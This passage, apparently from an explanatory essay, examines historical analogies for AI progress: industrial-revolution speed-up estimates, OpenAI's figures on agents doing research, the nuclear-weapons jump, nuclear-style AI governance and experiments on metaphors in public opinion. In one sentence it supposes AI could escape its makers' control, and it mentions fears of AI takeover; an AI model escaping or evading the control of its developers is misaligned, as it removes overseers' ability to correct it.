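Suppose AI research effort one day equals human effort, at 100 units each. A year later, human researchers would supply 104 units and AI 2,500, so the total would have grown 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their estimate is conservative because it counts only extra copies of the AI, though each copy would also become more capable.

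But 13 times the effort doesn't produce 13 times the progress, because the bottlenecks that slow the development of a new drug also apply to research as a whole. If 30% of the time needed for a century of progress is spent waiting for crops, patients and construction, that progress will still take at least 30 years. It can fit into a decade only if this waiting takes up no more than 10 of the original 100 years.

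AI could reduce that share by running many experiments at once, choosing them better or replacing some with simulations. This should help a lot in chip design, but much less in a twenty-year study of whether a drug prevents dementia. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development and particle physics. The more uneven progress is, the less it would resemble the last century, in which medicine, transport and manufacturing all advanced.

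They treat slow institutions mainly as a danger, because people would have to make decisions about new weapons much faster than they can think them through. Slow institutions could also limit the speed-up. Data centres need power, and a government that takes five years to approve a power station will still take five years unless it changes its procedures.

Another objection is that AI doesn't yet improve itself enough to keep the process going. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. In a simple model, feedback sustains itself if every 1% improvement in AI leads to at least another 1%. At a fifth of that strength, the first 1% leads to another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and the total never exceeds 1.25%. That would rule out a runaway process for now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate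 of 25-fold growth doesn't require one. They extrapolate from the gains companies already make by buying chips and improving their methods, so their estimate depends more on whether companies can keep paying for this.

### What OpenAI's figures show

By late 2026, there was some direct evidence about AI doing AI research. OpenAI reported in November that in October its agents had completed on their own an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

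Success also depended on the type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives estimated success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

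The figures are good evidence that MacAskill and Moorhouse's mechanism has begun to operate, since AI now does research work that people used to do. They are much weaker evidence about how fast research is advancing. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers have learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate rises even when the agents stay the same.

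The tasks are also only parts of a project. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said a person had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

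As AI agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their day on the ones agents can't do, and OpenAI expects these to limit progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Computing power for experiments may also limit it.

Judgement seems to be one of the harder things to automate. AI as Normal Technology tested open-ended research by giving agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars. The papers' original authors rejected both submissions, though they knew that AI had written them. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. Having 25 times as many agents of this kind would not be as useful as having 25 times as many good researchers.

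METR did try to measure the overall pace, and estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, notes that critics objected to how much data Anthropic had removed from the public version, and that spending on computing power had grown even faster. If the estimate is right, a doubling in so short a time is remarkable. But it applies to a single company, in a field where researchers can run most experiments on a computer. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would need a tenfold speed-up across much of science and engineering.

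Progress inside companies has also been slower than forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend would have predicted.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. It defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that can beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

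Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups consider 80% likely. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and don't reach an even chance until several years later. The forecasts are also for when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already corrected an earlier report after a reader found an error in how it framed a question of this type.

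The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The experts gave a 35% chance to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, 24% to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11% to something comparable to the rise of humans. The two highest levels together also total 35%.

That is surprising, because the same panel's dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts may think, as Karnofsky did, that AI could have effects on the scale of agriculture without matching people at everything. Others may have answered a vague question generously. The institute averaged the answers about impact but used medians for the dates, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

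The survey shows that informed people take the larger analogy seriously and that most of them don't share Hassabis's expectation of AGI within five years, but it can't show who is right. The panel answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and its forecasts may be too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

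### Whether the comparison is too tame

In both revolutions, growth depended on how fast people could come up with ideas and use them. Qureshi (2026), who writes for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI could remove this limit. Steam engines amplified what workers could do, but AI might take over invention itself, including the invention of better AI. Qureshi isn't sure that economic growth would explode, because bottlenecks might stop new ideas from raising output. She thinks society could change beyond recognition even if growth doesn't explode.

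Some argue that even the industrial revolution is too mild a comparison, and not only because of lost jobs. Mill owners replaced weavers with machines, but people still ran the mills, wrote the laws and led the protests. An AI that surpassed people at everything could do all of that too. On this view, it makes no sense to predict that today's jobs and politics would continue alongside superhuman AI, with only inventions coming faster. The change would be different in kind, so even an industrial revolution ten or a hundred times larger would not be an adequate comparison.

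Hanson's forecast shows that a larger economic change need not be a different kind of change. He expected far more growth than Hassabis describes, but he also expected property, trade and wages to survive. People would live on income from land and businesses while robots did most of the work. His critics could reply that people might not keep their property if they no longer controlled the economy. The history of industry can't settle that, because no earlier machine could own or manage anything.

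The argument also assumes that AI will surpass people at nearly everything, including judgement. If AI becomes excellent at coding and analysis but still needs people to choose what is worth doing, the industrial revolution may be a large enough comparison, or even too large. Even if AI surpasses people at judgement too, people may not hand over every decision to it. Voters could require a human judge, for example, even if an AI gave better rulings.

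## Conventional explosives and nuclear weapons

The industrial revolution changed the world over generations. People who expect general AI to change the world suddenly often compare it to the atomic bomb instead. The researcher Katja Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective.

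An atomic bomb does the same thing as TNT with far more energy, whereas the internet can do many things that a fax machine can't. Comparing a change in AI to the step from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons is therefore a claim about the change's size and speed, but not its scope. General AI differs from narrow AI in scope, so the comparison fits superintelligence better, where the difference is one of power.

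### Uranium and usable bombs

The size of the jump from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons depends on what one weighs. Splitting an atom of uranium-235 releases about 200 million electronvolts. A kilogram contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms, so splitting them all releases 8.21 × 10¹³ joules, according to University of Iowa Pressbooks' *Fission*. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.18 million joules, so uranium-235 gives nearly 20 million times as much energy per kilogram.

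The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4,400 kilograms, according to Atomic Archive's *Little Boy Bomb*. *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimates its yield at 15 kilotons, give or take 20%. The bomb therefore released as much energy as about 15 million kilograms of TNT, roughly 3,400 times its own weight.

Two kinds of waste explain the difference. Uranium made up 64 kilograms of the bomb, about one part in 69. Most of the rest was the casing, the heavy metal around the uranium, and the gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. The bomb blew itself apart after about 0.76 kilograms of the uranium, or one part in 84, had split. Dividing 20 million by 69 and then by 84 gives roughly 3,400.

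An air force has to carry the whole bomb, so 3,400 is the better figure for comparing usable weapons. It still slightly understates the atomic bomb's advantage, because it leaves out the conventional bomb's casing, which often made up about half the bomb's weight.

People can make the same mistake about AI by measuring one part of a task instead of the whole. For example, they might measure how fast a model drafts a contract but not how long a lawyer takes to check it.

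Weapons can also be compared by how many people they kill and how much they cost. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with incendiary bombs. At Hiroshima, a single aircraft killed a similar number with an atomic bomb. The atomic bomb was not obviously cheaper, though. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, in 2014 dollars, the energy in a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself and $16,800 from an early atomic bomb, or $111,000 with the cost of developing the bomb included. The TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the true gap was smaller, but there is no sign of a sudden fall in cost to match the sudden rise in power.

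### How often technologies jump

Nuclear weapons are a single case, and people remember them because they were so extreme. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for other cases. The researchers collected likely examples from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered rewards. They then looked for measures with enough historical data, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

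The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. The increase took only five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. They called a jump "large" if it counted as at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

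They studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
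| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
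| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |

Nuclear weapons rank second, behind the pyramid, whose figure comes from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of one trend but only 54 years ahead of the trend for structures still standing at the time, so AI Impacts' *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* lists the tower as a moderate jump.

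The number of years of earlier progress that the jump to nuclear weapons represents depends heavily on the assumed trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, writes that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT in roughly a thousand years. If that growth was exponential, strength doubled every 500 years, and reaching 4,500 times the strength of TNT would have taken about another 5,600 years. AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000 years. If growth was instead linear, the same two rounded figures give 3 million years. The jump is huge under either assumption, but its exact rank among discontinuities means little.

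On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper limit for technology in general, because it picked trends that seemed likely to have jumps. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so the average includes many centuries with few jumps and may be too low for modern technology.

Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. None of the six measures of how well a product did its main job had a large jump. Progress in general AI seems closer to this second kind of measure, which would make a jump less likely, though six measures are a small sample.

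Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. Grace found progress in chess so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. A breakthrough can therefore matter a great deal without being a jump in this sense, although both trends are in narrow AI.

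These results are good evidence against assuming that general AI will arrive in one leap, but much weaker evidence that change will be slow. A measure that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years without any jump. In such a field, a "large" jump, equal to 100 years of earlier progress, would require 100 doublings at once, a factor of about 10³⁰. That is almost impossible, however disruptive the technology is.

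A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Growth sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Explosives doubled in strength roughly every 500 years before 1945 and about every 18 months over the next 15 years. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons were 5 million times as effective as TNT.

### Does AI have a critical mass?

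Whether AI is likely to make a similar jump depends on whether it shares the causes of the nuclear one. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that the nuclear jump happened because nuclear reactions release about 100,000 times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with nothing in between for engineers to use. Nobody has found a similar gap between narrow and general AI. Language models, for instance, have passed through many intermediate levels of ability.

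Grace lists other possible causes, including the enormous cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. Also, by the time physicists learned that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. Fission was discovered in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. AI companies spend on that scale, but researchers have been trying to build general AI since the 1950s, so they have had much longer to make gradual progress.

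Some people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are thinking instead of the chain reaction inside a bomb. A splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, one split leads to about ten in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes two more, the number doubles every round, and about 80 rounds release most of the energy of a Hiroshima bomb in less than a millionth of a second. The critical mass is the amount of material at which each split causes one more on average.

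Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligence, has used the nuclear chain reaction as an analogy for AI that improves itself. The analogy describes feedback well. Naam thinks that, in its terms, AI is still well below critical mass.

The chain reaction has nothing to do with the jump from TNT to the atomic bomb. Grace points out that older explosives also work by chain reactions, so a chain reaction alone doesn't produce a jump in technology. Even if nuclear weapons had grown gradually stronger between 1938 and 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years' worth of progress at the old rate.

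Physicists could also measure how close they were to a self-sustaining chain reaction. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added each layer to their first reactor, and predicted which layer would be enough. AI companies have no equally reliable measure. They can estimate how much research their agents do, but not how much each improvement speeds up the next.

A better model for a jump in AI may be the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. Once one could, the record speed for crossing the ocean immediately rose about fourfold. AI agents face a similar threshold in long projects, where one error can ruin the whole job.

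### What researchers take from nuclear history

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence to the birth of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in Washington that February, where experts and two members of Congress discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. Most of these comparisons are about danger and control rather than energy.

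In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the peace researcher Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

| Problem | Nuclear history | A lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project | Secrecy may not keep rivals far behind |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence in the Cold War | Each side's ability to harm the other may hold both back |
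| International agreements | Inspections and arms treaties | Control the physical inputs, such as chips |
| Safety at home | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers should show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz finds that the comparison serves three purposes, none of which requires AI to be much like a bomb. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, such as deterrence, and examples of failed policies to avoid. It also makes bold ideas respectable, because serious people once proposed that countries hand their most dangerous technology to an international body.

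Hatz argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons can be instructive, in reply to critics who often object that the two are too different to compare. If inspections succeeded because nuclear material is hard to hide, and AI software is easy to hide, then anyone designing an AI treaty has reason to look for something else to inspect. Bartha's procedure for judging analogies works in much the same way.

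Her reply works when people know why a nuclear policy succeeded or failed. Finding differences alone isn't enough, since AI also differs from bridges and steamships. The review also can't show that the comparison leads to better policy. Hatz chose works that draw lessons from nuclear history and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so she was bound to find mostly people who thought the comparison useful.

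### An IAEA for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might eventually need a similar agency for superintelligence. Such an agency could set safety standards, inspect the largest AI projects and help countries share the benefits.

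The main objection is that nuclear weapons are one class of military device, while people use AI across the whole economy. Banning private companies from building nuclear bombs disrupts little else, but strict limits on general AI could affect hospitals, banks and schools. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, and the IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal to share them. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) adapts that proposal to AI. Countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep key inputs from countries that refused to join. But reactors mostly make electricity, so the IAEA has far fewer uses to monitor than an AI agency would.

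Software is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. An inspector can find that ten kilograms of plutonium are missing after a theft, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place.

Many proposals therefore focus on chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that governments could make an AI treaty about as manageable to check as nuclear treaties were, if they develop the methods in advance. That is a reasonable goal for large training runs, which need huge numbers of chips. Tracking chips would do less to control a finished model, because a thief with a copy can run it on far fewer. Chips also give off no radiation, so a secret data centre would be harder for inspectors to detect than secret nuclear material.

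Time is another problem. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. In about six years, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that can write an operating system. Companies rather than governments also lead its development, and no event has persuaded the world of its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Even without these difficulties, the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

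Most of the researchers Hatz reviews don't want an exact copy of the IAEA. Some would combine parts of several bodies, including the agencies for aviation and climate science. This seems sensible, although overlapping agencies could leave gaps that no one is responsible for.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Other people draw the opposite lesson from the same history. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. A year later President Trump compared the urgency of the new Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project. But the Genesis Mission aims to build AI tools for science from government data and supercomputers, a much more modest goal than racing to AGI.

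The Manhattan Project's leaders knew what they had to build and could test whether it worked, but definitions of AGI vary so much that a government might not know when it had succeeded. Private companies already have most of the talent and computers. Secrets also leaked from the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even wartime secrecy would leave a leading AI team little time to work on safety before rivals caught up.

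*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that a Manhattan Project for AI could provoke rivals to attack it. It proposes that states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such projects, which it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack if the other could still destroy it in return.

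A nuclear power can wait until missiles are on their way before it retaliates, but a country that wants to stop a superintelligence project has to act before the project succeeds, so it needs to know how close the project is. If it waits too long, its threat to intervene is worthless, and if it acts too early, it may start a conflict over a harmless data centre. Better ways to measure AI progress could make such mistakes less likely, but a rival would have good reason to hide its best results.

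Nuclear history can support both racing and restraint because both start from the belief that the technology is extremely powerful. Whoever builds it first might gain a great advantage, which is a reason to hurry, but it could also cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands, which is a reason for everyone to slow down. People tend to choose the race if they expect a rival to break any agreement, and have more reason to choose restraint if they think inspectors could detect violations.

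Supporters of a race cite the years 1942 to 1945, while supporters of international control cite 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have put the raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

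They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If AI followed the same order, countries would reach the main agreement only after at least two of them had built very dangerous systems. That would be a poor plan because AI, unlike a stockpiled bomb, could escape its makers' control.

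The race began partly because the Allies mistakenly feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 their investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near doing so, but the Americans carried on. In their defence, nobody could have been sure of this in 1942, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949. A government deciding whether to race today needs to find out whether its rival's AI programme is far from succeeding, as Germany's bomb programme was in 1944, or close to it, as the Soviet Union's was in 1948.

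## What experiments and surveys show about public understanding

People who compare AI to electricity or the atomic bomb usually hope to change how their listeners think about AI. Psychologists have tested whether a comparison can do this, and the best-known experiments are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The participants then suggested what Addison should do.

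These metaphors suggest different remedies. The psychologists had asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined a beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus all wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If readers apply the same thinking to crime, the beast metaphor should lead them to favour police and prisons (enforcement), and the virus metaphor should lead them to favour better schools and less poverty (reform).

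This is what happened in the first experiment, with 485 students. Four online experiments followed, each with a change to the method.

| What participants read | Answers counted | Beast group favouring enforcement | Virus group favouring enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metaphor in several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| The metaphor as one word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, after giving a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 220 | 64% | 65% |
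| One word in the first sentence, then a choice of what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, then the same choice | 172 | 31% | 36% |

Thinking about the word "beast" beforehand made no difference, so the metaphor worked only as a description of crime. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the report's last sentence, where it was freshest in people's minds. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. For example, the report mentioned the city's weakened "defense systems", which could suggest a police force to someone thinking of a beast and an immune system to someone thinking of a virus. If AI analogies work in the same way, one at the start of a speech should matter more than one at the end.

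Few people noticed the metaphor's influence. Only 3 to 15% named it as the part of the report that had affected them most, and most named the crime figures.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans favoured enforcement only 8 points more than everyone else. But 8 points is a small gap for such a political subject, so the metaphor's effect may have looked large partly because party mattered unusually little in these samples.

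### Attempts to repeat the result

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor still affected people who chose from a list of measures instead of suggesting their own. But *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reported four follow-up experiments, none of which found an effect. The first had 253 participants in the Netherlands, and the other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 American participants.

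Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without phrases such as "defense systems" that might reinforce the metaphor. Participants ranked five measures, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the first two experiments, the researchers also asked for people's views before they read the report. In the first American group, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 after, and the choice of word made no clear difference to the shift.

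Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed one of the five measures. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people in the earlier study had rated these programmes 59, but a new group rated them 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified them as reform. They then combined part of the other team's data with their own new experiment, and found that 34% of the beast group and 30% of the virus group chose enforcement.

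Researchers who recode answers after seeing the results may settle on the coding that gives the result they expect. A further experiment avoided this problem by giving 521 people only two choices, police patrols or better education. In the beast group, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% in the virus group.

Even these results are fragile, because in a plain comparison of the percentages, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The first gap passed that level in a statistical model that included age, sex and politics, and the second result passed it in a test of whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Party also mattered much more this time. Among Republicans, 71% chose patrols, compared with 49% of Democrats, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's.

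Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment with 115 German students and graduates and called the result a successful replication. But they found the effect only after leaving out the 26% of people whose answers mixed both approaches equally. They also used a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction and makes a significant result easier to get.

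A one-word metaphor therefore probably changes few people's answers. The first experiment found an effect of 18 percentage points on answers about crime policy, but the true effect may be around 5 points, or zero.

AI analogies could have a larger effect than crime metaphors. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors matter only when people need them to understand a subject, and most people already have a clear idea of crime. AI is less familiar, and speakers usually extend an AI analogy beyond a single word. Both are reasonable grounds to expect a larger effect, but experiments on crime can't confirm it.

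### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged those groups into 20.

The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). About 1% compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

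None of the 20 groups is about past technologies that changed society. The closest group describes AI as a force shaping the future (5%) and includes a comparison of its arrival to the time "when smartphones took over". But the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which prompts people to describe a mechanism rather than a historical change. People who answered "a calculator" might still have compared AI to the internet if asked how much it would change their lives.

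The answers changed quickly. Comparisons with a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common, while those with a computer or a search engine became rarer. People seem to have moved towards a more general idea of AI, since an assistant does many jobs and a search engine does one, although nobody asked them directly how broad they thought AI was.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each comparison made AI sound. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period.

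They scored warmth and competence by how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words for those traits. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. This method is crude, since it rated both "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. Such errors may average out over thousands of answers, but the percentages are still hard to interpret because the scale runs from −1 to 1, and a small rise from a score near zero is a large percentage increase.

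The comparisons people made for AI were related to how much they trusted it and how willing they were to adopt it. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the comparisons and their scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more.

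Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these links don't show that the comparisons caused the attitudes. Someone who already trusts AI may describe it more kindly. Frequent use also predicted both trust and adoption better than any comparison did.

### Social progress or Pandora's box

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues ran an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. Some people read a message that presented AI as social progress, while others read one that presented it as a "Pandora's box". The first group was more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Because the researchers decided who read which message, the experiment can show that the message caused the difference.

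Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures alone didn't change opinions, but they changed how the messages affected people. A speaker's slides may therefore affect how an audience responds to an analogy.

This is good evidence that descriptions of AI can affect support for it. It is weaker evidence about historical analogies, because "social progress" and "Pandora's box" are clear judgments about whether AI is good or bad, while a comparison to electricity leaves more for the listener to work out. Bingaman and colleagues also measured whether people supported AI, not what they expected it to do. Two people could both expect AI to bring about an industrial revolution and still disagree about whether to support it.

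### Metaphors about bias

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, describes interviews, focus groups and surveys with 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. In interviews, researchers compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood. Their surveys tested four metaphors: amplifying, echoing, mining, and shredding a document and taping it back together.

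Nearly all of these comparisons explain how AI can pick up society's prejudices from its data. None of them is about how much AI will change the world or how soon.

The effects were modest. People who read that AI amplifies bias scored about 4% lower than people who read nothing on a measure of the belief that AI is unbiased. The echo metaphor increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% when the message also described AI as serving powerful people. Without that claim, the increase was under 2% and could easily have been due to chance.

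The experiments can't separate the effect of a metaphor from that of the facts and arguments around it, because the comparison group read nothing. The researchers also tested 32 messages, each on several measures. Even if no message had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would pass their main threshold for statistical significance by chance.

The FrameWorks Institute wants people to think about present harms, such as biased policing, rather than an AI takeover. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that "it isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure some participants who had feared that AI could one day "take over". Examples from policing, child welfare and health care also turned the discussion from existential threats to preventing harm.

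It isn't clear that people should find the definition reassuring. A chess program beats its opponents without being aware of anything, and an AI could also cause a disaster without awareness. The definition may correct a mistake about consciousness, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The evidence is also thin, since the focus groups had only 36 participants and the interviews 100. A change of subject in a focus group doesn't show that people now think a catastrophe is less likely, or that worrying about catastrophe makes them less concerned about bias. To test this, researchers would have to give some people messages about everyday harms and others messages about catastrophe, then ask everyone about both.

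### What people take "AI" to mean

People who are told that "AI finds patterns in data" before answering a poll will probably think of narrow AI, because that definition describes a spam filter well but gives little idea of an AI that can design an operating system. Those who have just watched a film about killer robots may think of superintelligence instead.

People's ideas about AI vary widely when they aren't given a definition. When the FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people to define AI, the answers had four main themes: AI imitates human intelligence, people create it, it is a form of computation, and it is a sentient being that acts on its own. Cheng and colleagues collected equally varied answers, which ranged from calculators to gods.

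Poll results can therefore change even if nobody's opinion does. Suppose 70% of people who think of narrow tools when they hear "AI" support developing it, and 30% of those who think of superintelligence do. If one person in ten thinks of superintelligence, total support is 66%. If four in ten do, it falls to 54%, although support within each group is unchanged. The comparisons in Cheng and colleagues' survey changed noticeably in 16 months, so polls that track attitudes to "AI" over several years may partly be measuring changes in what people take the word to mean.

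Pollsters could largely avoid this problem by describing a system instead of naming it. They could ask separately about software that only reads X-rays, an assistant that does most office work, and a future system that surpasses experts at everything. Someone might reasonably want more of the first, rules for the second and a ban on the third, and a single question about AI would not show those differences.

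### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

Anthropic surveyed its own staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

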